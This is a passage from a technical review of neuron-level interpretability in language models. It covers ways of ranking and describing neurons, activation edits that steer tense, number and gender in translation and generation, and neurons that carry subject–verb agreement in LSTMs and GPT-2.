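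### Scoring methods by how far they agree

Nobody knows the correct ranking of BERT's neurons for nouns, so Fan and colleagues scored six ranking methods by how much they agree with one another. Five were Probeless, the Gaussian search, and linear probes with lasso, ridge and elastic-net penalties. The sixth, intersection over union (IoU), counts a neuron as active when its activation exceeds a high threshold. It divides the number of words where the neuron is active and the label applies by the number where the neuron is active, the label applies, or both.

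They first showed why probe accuracy is a poor way to test a ranking. An unpenalised linear probe reached 97% accuracy on 50 neurons chosen by the ridge method, 94% on 50 chosen by Probeless and 86% on 50 random ones. Because the test uses a linear probe, it may favour the ridge method's neurons, which were also selected by a linear probe.

Let $S_m$ be the top $s$ neurons according to method $m$, and $M$ the number of methods. The average overlap quoted earlier for the three penalties is

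$$o(m,m') = \frac{|S_m \cap S_{m'}|}{|S_m \cup S_{m'}|}, \qquad \text{AvgOverlap}_m = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m' \neq m} o(m,m').$$

Two lists of ten with five neurons in common have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. The other score, NeuronVote, also accounts for order. To score a method, it gives each neuron on each of the other methods' lists $s$ points minus the neuron's position, so higher-ranked neurons earn more. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the method's score is the overlap between its own list and the consensus list. The table gives averages for parts of speech in layers 1, 6 and 12 of BERT, with lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

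| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Probeless also came first in most layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R. The elastic net was slightly ahead in a few cases, such as parts of speech in BERT's first layer (0.501 against 0.497). In BERT's last layer, Probeless had a much larger lead (0.515 against 0.391). Fan and colleagues' printed formula does not take an absolute value. Taken literally, it would put a neuron with strongly negative activations on nouns at the bottom of the noun ranking, however informative it was.

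These scores depend on which methods are included. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several similar methods can skew the votes towards the neurons they share, and the elastic net and lasso shared up to 64% of their neurons. All six methods also use the same labelled words, so a neuron that responds only to frequent nouns could get votes from all of them.

Low agreement also doesn't show that a method is wrong. Unlike Probeless, the Gaussian search avoids selecting neurons that are near-copies of each other. This probably explains how its ranking can have the least agreement here and still be the best for small sets in Antverg and Belinkov's tests. Agreement is better evidence of which neurons individually have a strong signal than of which set is the most informative.

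### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers also interpret neurons without labels, by reading the words or sentences that activate a neuron most and describing what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with 624,712 sentences from four collections of text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They represented each sentence by BERT's final-layer vector for the marker at its start, so the neurons are again dimensions of the residual stream.

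Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each collection by itself suggests a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have nothing in common. On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

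The annotators also looked at the top ten sentences for random directions in the same space, and at sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of 25 sets for neurons, 82% of 33 sets for random directions and 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. The paper gives no confidence intervals, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 61% to 91% for the neurons and from 5% to 31% for the randomly chosen sentences. Top sentences therefore clearly look more meaningful than randomly chosen ones, but those for neurons look no more meaningful than those for random directions.

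Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the sentences furthest along any direction are different in each. Nearby sentences resemble each other, so the top ten often share a topic even if the direction means nothing. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

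Some neurons did behave consistently. When the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation, 1.6% of neuron–word pairs had a word that became steadily more common as activation rose in all four collections, or steadily less common in all four. This would almost never happen by chance. The words that most often rose or fell steadily included "can", "is", "are" and "was", which suggests a link with grammar that a neuron's ten top sentences would be unlikely to reveal.

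The problem may be smaller for other kinds of neuron. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token should behave more consistently. It reports that their top prompts came from at least two parts of a mixed collection, but this is only weak evidence of consistency. Bau and colleagues' translation neurons deserve more caution because they come from models trained only on UN documents.

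### Scoring a description

Checks published in 2025 and 2026 show that common ways of scoring a neuron's description can give high scores to wrong descriptions. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by corrupting the correct labels for a neuron. They either removed a random half of the positive labels or added random ones until there were twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve.

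A neuron might have activation 1 on plural nouns, which make up 1% of the words, and 0 on everything else. If the labels cover only half of the plurals, the correlation between activation and label falls from 1 to 0.71, but the difference in average activation between labeled and unlabeled words falls only from 1 to 0.995. The difference in averages therefore barely distinguishes "plural noun" from a description that is much too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues compare descriptions of one neuron, whereas Probeless compares neurons for one property, so their result doesn't invalidate the Probeless ranking. But it does mean that a high Probeless score can't establish exactly what a neuron responds to.

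Top examples alone can't show that a description of a neuron is too broad. If a neuron responds to plural nouns, every top example fits "noun" as well as "plural noun". *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) therefore has human raters judge inputs from across the whole range of activations.

Rare properties need far more data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with vision models, but their error bounds apply to any neuron. For AUC, if a share $\rho$ of $N$ independent examples has the property, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most

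$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)N}}.$$

With 10,000 words and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is 0.03 for a property that half the words have and 0.14 for one that 1% of them have. Choosing the best of $K$ candidates replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/K$, so for the best of 768 neurons, the bound for the rarer property rises to 0.23. Actual errors are usually smaller than these worst-case bounds, but the best of many neurons on a rare label may well rank first by chance.

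Automated scoring can reward predictions that ignore the description being tested. In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 describes a neuron and then predicts its activation on each token from the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 GPT-2 XL neurons scored this way. The test data for each neuron list its most activating sequences first. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout the first five sequences had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Chen recommends reporting the scores of such rules and of shuffled descriptions beside every result. On ordinary text, another model scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions of 49 autoencoder features and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it was clearly using the descriptions.

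Many existing descriptions may be poor. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 autoencoder features from Gemma 3 27B and their descriptions on the public site Neuronpedia. Only 45 features had top examples with a coherent pattern, and the description was accurate for 23 of these.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, builds several of these controls into a difference-of-averages score for MLP neurons. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, writes code, and the properties are elements of the Python language. To find neurons for loops, Wilam generates prompts in which "for" begins a loop (set A) and prompts in which it appears elsewhere, such as in a comment (set B). With $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ as the neuron's average and standard deviation on ordinary code at similar positions, the score is

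$$\operatorname{mean}_A(z) - \operatorname{mean}_B(z), \qquad z = \frac{x - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}.$$

Subtracting set B removes the response to the word itself, and dividing by $\sigma_0$ removes the advantage that n2 had in the Probeless example. Wilam also generates each set twice to measure how much the score depends on the particular prompts, and shuffles the A and B labels to measure what scores arise by chance. Even so, grouping positions more coarsely when measuring $\sigma_0$ led to different top neurons. An English version could compare "saw" as a verb with "saw" as a noun.

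### Checks for a claim about one neuron

Suppose a researcher claims that neuron 300 in some layer tracks past tense. The evidence should include the following:

1. The ranking that produced the neuron beats random and reversed rankings under the same probe, and also under a probe that played no part in the ranking.
2. The probe does much worse on random labels for each word, and on labels that depend only on position.
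3. The neuron separates past from present verbs, not just verbs from other words, and does so for verbs that the probe didn't see in training.
4. The result holds on new text from a different source, such as novels if the search used news.
5. Correlation or F1 over all the words, not only the top examples, supports "past tense" over both "verb" and "verb ending in -ed".
6. The neuron does better than the best of an equal number of random directions, if the claim is that tense aligns with single neurons.
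7. Changing the activation changes the tense of the output. Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism of earlier work is that a neuron can encode a property that the model doesn't use.

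## Changing activations to control tense, number and gender

Probes and rankings can show that a neuron's activation varies with tense. To test whether such neurons also affect the tense of a translation, Bau and colleagues overwrote the activations of a few encoder neurons and had the decoder translate from the altered state. They hoped this control might eventually reduce bias, such as when Google Translate turned Turkish sentences with a gender-neutral pronoun into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse".

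### The control protocol

To change past tense to present in an English–Spanish system, the procedure is as follows:

1. Tag the source and target sentences of a development set with spaCy, which gives each verb a tense.
2. Work out which Spanish word translates which English word, using an automatic aligner trained on 2 million UN sentences.
3. For every encoder neuron, fit a small classifier that predicts the tense of the Spanish word from the neuron's activation at the English word. Rank the neurons by how well they predict it.
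4. At every past-tense word, set the top $k$ neurons to a new value $\alpha$ and let the decoder translate.
5. Tag and align the new translation. The edit succeeds if the English word now aligns with a Spanish word in the present tense.

Step 3 predicts a property of the Spanish word because Spanish marks some properties that English doesn't, such as the grammatical gender of nouns. One neuron in this encoder is strongly positive at "islands", "activities" and "measures", which are feminine in Spanish, and strongly negative at "states", "principles" and "aspects", which are masculine.

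The paper gives the new activation as

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the neuron's average activation for the value to change from, $\mu_2$ is its average for the value to change to, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Suppose a neuron averages −0.3 on past verbs and 0.2 on present ones. To change past to present, $\mu_1 - \mu_2$ is −0.5, which gives:

| $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | Effect |
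|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | further into the past |
| 0 | −0.3 | average past verb |
| −1 | 0.2 | average present verb |
| −2 | 0.7 | beyond the average present verb |

With these definitions, only a negative $\beta$ moves the neuron towards the target. A positive $\beta$ would do so if $\mu_1$ were the target's average, so the paper's two definitions may be swapped.

### Results for translation

Tense was the easiest property to control. The table shows what happened in the English–Spanish system when Bau and colleagues changed only the neuron that best predicted tense.

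| Edit | Words | Now past | Now present | Both | Neither | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1,225 | 85 | 820 | 9 | 311 | 67% |
| Present to past | 3,235 | 1,586 | 256 | 30 | 1,363 | 49% |

The translation kept only the original tense in 7% of cases in one direction and 8% in the other. The two success rates differ mainly because present-tense verbs were more often aligned with no tensed word (42% against 25%). Bau and colleagues count these cases as partial successes because the edit erased the tense. However, the table has no counts for unmodified translations, in which a translator may also turn a verb into a noun or change its tense. Some of the successes and "neither" cases may therefore be unrelated to the edit.

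Number and gender were harder to control than tense. Changing the top five neurons gave the desired number 37% of the time and the desired gender 21% of the time, and changing more neurons didn't help.

At the best setting for tense, BLEU fell by about 2 points, compared with 15 to 20 points from zeroing 50 highly ranked neurons. Part of the 2-point loss is unavoidable, because a translation that correctly switches to the present tense no longer matches a reference in the past tense.

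### One phrase at several strengths

Bau and colleagues also translated "The interested parties" while setting one number neuron to different values at the word "parties". This neuron's activation is negative on plural nouns and positive on singular ones.

| $\alpha$ | Spanish output | Rough meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | "open particular" (plural) |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | "interested observations" |
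| −0.25 to 0 | Las partes interesadas | "the interested parties" |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | "the interested party" |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | "interested question" |
| 0.5 and 1 | Gran útil | "great useful" (singular) |

At 0.125 the article and the adjective become singular along with the noun, although the edit applied only to "parties". Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which has learned to produce phrases whose words agree. At 0.25 the noun is wrong, and at 0.5 the output is nonsense, although still singular. The edit therefore works only within a narrow range, and the neuron affects word choice as well as number.

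Strong edits can also take a neuron outside its normal range. Activations in an LSTM's hidden state normally stay between −1 and 1, but to change "supported" to the present tense, Bau and colleagues set tense neurons to 10 in an Arabic system, −20 in a French one and −50 in a Chinese one. Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so the Chinese output gained 正在, a marker for an action in progress. Bau and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand. The examples show that the decoder responds to these neurons, but not that values the encoder can produce would change the tense.

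### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov's second criticism of earlier work is that it measures only encoded information, which a probe can recover from the activations, and not used information, which the model relies on to produce its output. Bau and colleagues' results show that the two can differ considerably. A neuron in their English–Spanish system detects plural nouns with an F1 of 0.87, while the tense neuron in their English–Arabic system reached only 0.56. Yet number was much harder to control than tense. F1 scores for different properties and systems aren't strictly comparable, but finding a neuron that predicts a property well doesn't guarantee control over that property.

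Antverg and Belinkov tested whether multilingual BERT uses the information in its neurons. They gave the model complete sentences, so its normal output at each position was the word already there. For every word that has the property, they changed the top $k$ neurons of a ranking in layer 2, 7 or 12, then ran the remaining layers to see which words the model produced.

They compared ablation with activation shift, which they call "translation" in the geometric sense. The shift moves each neuron from the average for the current value $z$ towards the average for another value $z'$:

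$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big).$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. Suppose the top neuron averages 0.5 on feminine words and 0.3 on masculine ones, and its activation is 0.6 at a particular feminine word. Shifting the word to masculine changes the activation to $0.6 + 8 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -1.0$, far beyond the masculine average. This edit preserves differences between words, whereas Bau and colleagues set a neuron to the same value for every edited word. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 after trying maximum coefficients from 1 to 12. Low values rarely changed the property, and high ones caused more unrelated errors.

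They measured the error rate, which is the share of words that the model no longer reproduces. They also measured "correct lemma, wrong value", the share of all predictions that have the right dictionary form but a different value of the property. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" doesn't. In a good edit, the second score is high and the error rate is not much higher, so most of the changes are the intended ones.

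### Ablation compared with activation shift

The difference between the two edits was very large. These are the results for Spanish gender in layer 2, using the top 50 of 768 neurons in the Probeless ranking:

| Edit | Right lemma, wrong gender | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Activation shift | 37% | 49% |
| Ablation | 0% | 1% |

The shift changed the gender of more than a third of the words but altered another 12% in other ways. By contrast, in most of the cases that Antverg and Belinkov tested, ablating (zeroing) up to about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not affect the output. Beyond that, the model began to produce common words such as "and" and "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons ablated it mostly produced punctuation. Ablating the lowest-ranked neurons first sometimes gave a better score than starting with the highest-ranked.

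The model may still use the 50 neurons. In the redundant code from the first section, four identical neurons average +1 on plural words and −1 on singular ones. Suppose the next layer adds their activations and treats the word as plural if the sum is positive.

| Edit to one neuron of a plural word | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | plural |
| Ablation | 3 | plural |
| Shift to the singular average | 2 | plural |
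| Shift with a coefficient of 8 | −12 | singular |

The strong shift works because it outweighs the three unedited copies. The model uses all four neurons, but neither edit shows how much it normally relies on each one.

A strong edit can succeed through a unit that the model doesn't normally use for the purpose. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give an example from Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. One feature strongly promoted plural verbs when they activated it at the end of prompts like "The man that the dog sees". The next verb should agree with "man", but in unedited runs the feature's activation varied with the number of "dog". They concluded that Pythia doesn't use the feature for this kind of agreement. They now also check that a feature takes clearly different values on singular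 and plural prompts in the unedited model.

### Which ranking finds the neurons in use

Antverg and Belinkov compared the Probeless ranking with those from the linear and Gaussian probes. For each ranking, they added neurons until the score stopped rising noticeably. In multilingual BERT, Probeless reached the highest score in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, property and layer, and the linear ranking in the other five. Probeless also tended to need fewer neurons. For English tense in layer 2, it reached 38% with 30 neurons, while the linear ranking reached 39% with 60 and the Gaussian ranking 26% with 150. In XLM-R, Probeless and the linear ranking scored about the same, and the Gaussian ranking again scored lower.

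The Gaussian ranking had been best at choosing small sets of neurons for a probe. Antverg and Belinkov take its poor results here as evidence that the model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds. They also conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses, though not only for the property in question, since it had a considerably higher error rate than the other two.

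However, the test favours Probeless. The size of the shift depends on the difference between a neuron's averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. Its neurons therefore receive the largest edits, which could explain both the higher scores and the additional errors. The test disadvantages the Gaussian search, because the near-copies that the search skips keep their old values and work against the edit. Comparing edits of the same total size would better show which neurons the model uses.

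### Why tense yields more easily than gender

Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are spread across more neurons than tense, so changing a few neurons has less effect. A simpler explanation for gender is that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the decoder can change it only by choosing a different noun, whereas a verb has both past and present forms. When the researchers changed a gender neuron at "parties", the translation went from *partes* to *partidos*, which usually means political parties. For "questions", it went from *cuestiones* to *temas*. Where the gender didn't change, there may have been no suitable synonym.

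This can't explain the difficulty with number, since most nouns have a singular and a plural. Part of the reason may be that an English verb or determiner can also show that the subject is plural, and the decoder can still use that information after an edit to the noun. Antverg and Belinkov avoid some of this conflict by editing every word that has the property.

In their experiments, tense was not always the easiest property. The table shows the average percentage score over the three layers using the Probeless ranking. The last three rows are for versions of BERT trained on a single language.

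| Model | Tense | Number | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, English | 39 | 11 | – |
| Multilingual BERT, Spanish | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Multilingual BERT, French | 12 | 26 | 20 |
| English BERT | 51 | 16 | – |
| Spanish BERT | 48 | 53 | 39 |
| French BERT | 12 | 44 | 23 |

Tense is far easier to control than number in English but harder in French. In Spanish, tense is harder to control than gender in the multilingual model but easier in the Spanish model. Using the linear ranking raises the French model's tense score from 12% to 28%, above its gender score. A noun with a fixed gender can't count as a success when the lemma has to stay the same, so the successes for gender must come mostly from words with forms for both genders, such as articles and adjectives.

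How easily a property can be controlled therefore depends on the language, the model and the task. Bau and colleagues' success rates are only weak evidence that gender is more distributed across neurons than tense is.

### Gender in later models

Two later studies of gender in transformer translation examined attention heads instead of editing neurons. In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that respond to gender cues such as pronouns. In OPUS-MT, a single head in an early layer attended to these cues. In mBART and NLLB-200, the response was spread more widely, and these two models chose the correct gender more often. Localised gender information therefore doesn't necessarily indicate a better translation system, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

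*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) compared Llama 2 with TowerBase, which was trained further on translation data, and TowerInstruct, which was also trained to follow instructions. Attention from the translated profession to the feminine cue increased most between Llama 2 and TowerBase, but the models' tendency to default to masculine forms fell markedly only with TowerInstruct. TowerBase thus seems to have picked up the cue without making much use of it in its translations.

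In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) edited neurons to control gendered English wording, such as "she" and "actress", rather than grammatical gender. They scored each MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by how much more active it was on one kind of sentence (feminine, masculine or neutral) than on the other two. They then asked the model to rewrite a sentence in one of the three forms while switching off the neurons for the other two.

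The edit had a small effect on word counts, raising the share of words with the requested gender by at most 0.89 percentage points, or about one extra word in every five or six sentences of 20 words. Human ratings improved more, with the share of outputs judged to have the requested gender rising from 85% to 99% for one annotator and from 87% to 94% for the other. One of the annotators found that the output preserved the meaning slightly more often with the edit, while the other reported a fall from 93% to 86%.

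You and colleagues compared their neurons only with those chosen by two other selection methods, not with random neurons, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is specific to gender. Most of the selected neurons were in the first few layers, particularly with the larger of the two datasets. They may mainly detect gendered words in the input, since the researchers chose them by their responses to existing sentences rather than their effect on new ones.

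### Editing features and whole vectors

Many recent experiments on grammatical control edit directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They had the models translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at a multiple of its highest normal activation. Editing a single feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, though it often failed for some properties. The edits rarely changed other grammatical properties. They measured these outcomes by feeding the translations back into the model and applying probes, so probe errors affect the results.

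They also had to tune the strength for each property and language, and extreme values could make the model repeat one token endlessly. Some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the text the model produced. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that representing a grammatical concept and generating it may be partly separate processes. If so, choosing features or neurons by their effect on a probe will sometimes select the wrong ones for controlling the model's output.

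Solinsky and Pakhomov avoided extreme values by swapping a feature's activation between matching singular and plural sentences. In "The dogs in the park", they gave the feature the value it has in "The dog in the park", and measured how far the model's preference for singular verbs moved towards its preference in the singular sentence. They then did the reverse. The table shows these shifts as a percentage of the gap in preference between the two sentences, for the strongest number feature of each model's input embeddings.

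| Model | Plural to singular | Singular to plural |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 67% |

Almost all the number features they found in the embeddings were high for plurals and low for singulars. They infer that these models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. This would explain why removing the plural feature works better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but in Llama, which has the same kind of feature, adding it works better. The success rate of an edit in one direction may therefore poorly predict the success rate in the other, as in Bau and colleagues' results for tense.

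Whole-vector steering adds a direction to the entire residual stream, which can change every neuron at once. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used it to control tense and aspect (for example, whether an action is ongoing or completed) in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They calculated a direction for each tense and aspect from labelled sentences and added it at one layer each time the model generated a token.

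When free to write any sentence, Llama produced the desired tense without degenerate text 94% of the time, and Qwen did so 96% of the time. For aspect, the figures were 66% and 51%. Success was much lower when the task was to repeat a sentence or put it into another tense, ranging from 73% for tense in Qwen to 18% for aspect in both models. These rates aren't comparable with Bau and colleagues' 67%, because the models and tasks differ and Klerings and colleagues judged success with a probe.

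The main side effect was a change of topic. Llama wrote about a sunset over the ocean without steering, but about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense. Even in the repetition task, steering "He has thought about this" towards the past produced "He had not thought about anything else". The timing of the steering also mattered. In another repetition example, steering just before the verb changed "It is snowing" to "It was snowing", but steering throughout the sentence produced an output beginning "It was a day".

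Adding the direction for the new tense or aspect generally worked better than also subtracting the full direction for the old one. An activation shift does both, since it adds the difference between two averages. Applied to every neuron with the same coefficient, it would be a form of whole-vector steering. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments with Probeless, the score in multilingual BERT stopped rising noticeably after 30 to 120 neurons, depending on the property and layer, but further edits could still add unrelated errors. Editing only selected neurons may therefore help to limit side effects, even when the property is spread over dozens of neurons.

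## Neurons behind agreement and other syntax

Agreement links two words, whereas tense, number and gender each belong to one. To continue "The boys near the car" with "greet" rather than "greets", a language model has to keep the number of "boys" available while it processes "near the car", even though "car" is singular. The model's choice of verb shows directly whether it used that number, so researchers can disable a neuron and count the wrong verbs without needing a probe or a tagger.

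### Two neurons that carry number to a distant verb

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 neurons. Each neuron is one position in a layer's state, with its own memory value, hidden value and gates. The researchers zeroed each of the 1,300 neurons in turn and measured how often the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. They generated the test sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

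Two neurons in the second layer stood out: number 776, which matters only when the subject is plural, and number 988, which matters only when it is singular. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a dash where removing the neuron lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

| Example | Intact model | Without 776 (plural) | Without 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
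| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

No other neuron consistently reduced accuracy to about chance in the hard sentences, where the intervening noun differs in number from the subject. This is strong evidence of localisation. Lakretz and colleagues also got the same main results in models with different starting weights and settings.

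On natural sentences, removing the plural neuron lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing the singular neuron lowered it by less than 10 points. A search that used only natural text could have missed the singular neuron. The intact model also makes more errors on singular subjects when a plural noun intervenes. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it defaults to the plural verb form when uncertain, because that form is also the infinitive and therefore more frequent.

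### How the neurons handle an intervening noun

The LSTM equations from the first section show what a number neuron has to do. At "boys", its forget gate $f$ should be 0 and its input gate $i$ should be 1, so that the memory value $c$ becomes the new content, say −1. At "near", "the" and "car", $f$ should be 1 and $i$ should be 0, which keeps $c$ at −1 whatever the new noun is. Just before the verb, the output gate $o$ should be 1, giving a hidden value of $\tanh(-1) = -0.76$. If the neuron's output weight is −2 for "greet" and +2 for "greets", it multiplies the odds of "greet" over "greets" by about 21.

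The two neurons' average gate values follow this pattern closely. The main exception is that the input gate stays partly open for one word after the subject. This may help with compounds such as "the car dealers", where the second noun determines the number.

The gates need a signal for when to open and close. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from the neurons' activations, how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence's grammatical tree. The model explained 85% of the variance, and a few neurons had unusually large weights. One of these, neuron 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its activity drops sharply after the main verb.

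Neuron 1150 has exceptionally strong connections to the number neurons. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. So while it is active, it pushes $f$ towards 1 and $i$ towards 0, which protects the stored number. When its activation turns negative after the verb, it pushes both gates in the opposite direction.

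The ablation evidence for the syntax neuron, 1150, is weaker than for the number neurons. Zeroing the whole group of neurons with large weights reduced accuracy on sentences with an intervening noun more than zeroing random groups of the same size did, although one of the five results narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Zeroing 1150 alone did not have the large effect that zeroing 776 or 988 had. The evidence for its role comes mainly from its activation pattern and its connections.

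The model has a second, more distributed code for number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the neurons except 776 and 988. It worked for the first few words, but at the intervening noun it began to predict that noun's number. They identified ten neurons that track the number of the latest noun. Zeroing those ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of ten.

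This explains why the model still handles the easy sentences when either long-range neuron is removed. It may also explain some of the intact model's errors. The long-range neurons were almost always right, even when the model chose the wrong verb, so the short-range neurons may sometimes have overridden them. The same property is therefore localised for distant verbs and distributed for nearby ones within a single LSTM.

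### Swapping one activation at a time

A transformer doesn't have to carry grammatical number from word to word, because attention can retrieve it from the subject's position. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons involved in agreement in five sizes of GPT-2 and two other transformers, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They studied as many neurons per layer as the embedding has dimensions (768 in GPT-2 small), so these are not the MLP neurons, which are more numerous.

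Their method, causal mediation analysis, gives a neuron the activation it would have had if the subject had the other number. This avoids the extreme values that some of the edits in the previous section required. For a prompt $u$ and a verb $v$, the starting point is the ratio

$$y(u,v) = \frac{p(\text{wrong form of } v \mid u)}{p(\text{correct form of } v \mid u)}.$$

"Wrong" and "correct" always refer to the original prompt. The natural indirect effect of a neuron $z$ is the average relative change in this ratio when the prompt stays the same but the neuron takes its activation $z'$ from the prompt with the other number:

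$$\text{NIE}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{u,v}\left[\frac{y_{z \leftarrow z'}(u,v)}{y(u,v)} - 1\right].$$

The total effect is the same quantity when the subject itself changes, which lets every neuron change with it.

Take the prompt "The mother behind the cars" and the verb "approve", with invented probabilities:

| Run | p("approves") | p("approve") | $y$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.020 | 0.0010 | 0.05 | – |
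| Subject changed to "mothers" | 0.001 | 0.0300 | 30 | total: 599 |
| One neuron swapped | 0.020 | 0.0015 | 0.075 | indirect: 0.5 |

Swapping the neuron raises the odds of the wrong verb by half, but the model still prefers the right one by 13 to 1. The measure can therefore detect a neuron that contributes to agreement even if swapping it doesn't change which verb the model prefers. Counting wrong verbs, as Lakretz and colleagues did, would miss such a neuron. But a few prompts with very large ratios can dominate the measure's average.

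Finlayson and colleagues tested 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects kept growing towards the last layers when the subject and verb were adjacent, as in "The athlete confuses". When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Randomly initialised models showed almost no effect beyond the first layer.

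Finlayson and colleagues infer that these models have two mechanisms for agreement, much like the short-range and long-range neurons in the LSTM. The split may follow from the architecture. If the subject is the last word of the prompt, the model predicts the verb from the subject's own position, so it doesn't have to move the subject's number to another position. XLNet, which learns to predict words in many orders, had the second pattern for every structure.

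In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest effects in each layer were weaker and more evenly spread across layers. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that larger models distribute agreement over more neurons. Part of the difference could come from the 5% cut-off, which selects 38 neurons per layer in GPT-2 small but 80 in GPT-2 XL. Even if both models relied on the same number of neurons, the average over the top 80 would be lower than the average over the top 38.

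They also compared the top 5% of neurons for different structures. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium, similar structures shared more of these neurons, roughly as a linguist would expect. But they chose the layer that best fitted this expectation out of 24, so the match is probably closer than it would be in a layer chosen in advance.

GPT-2 always preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the plural verb is GPT-2's default. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that models default to the singular for nouns. The two findings are compatible because English adds an ending to plural nouns and to singular verbs, so in both cases the default would be the form without the ending.

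### Finding neurons with minimal pairs

Single-neuron swaps require a separate run for every neuron and a property that researchers can reverse in the prompt. Another method, borrowed from neuroscience, compares activations under two conditions and selects the neurons whose activations differ most. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a human brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) gave language models 240 sentences and 240 such lists, all 12 words long.

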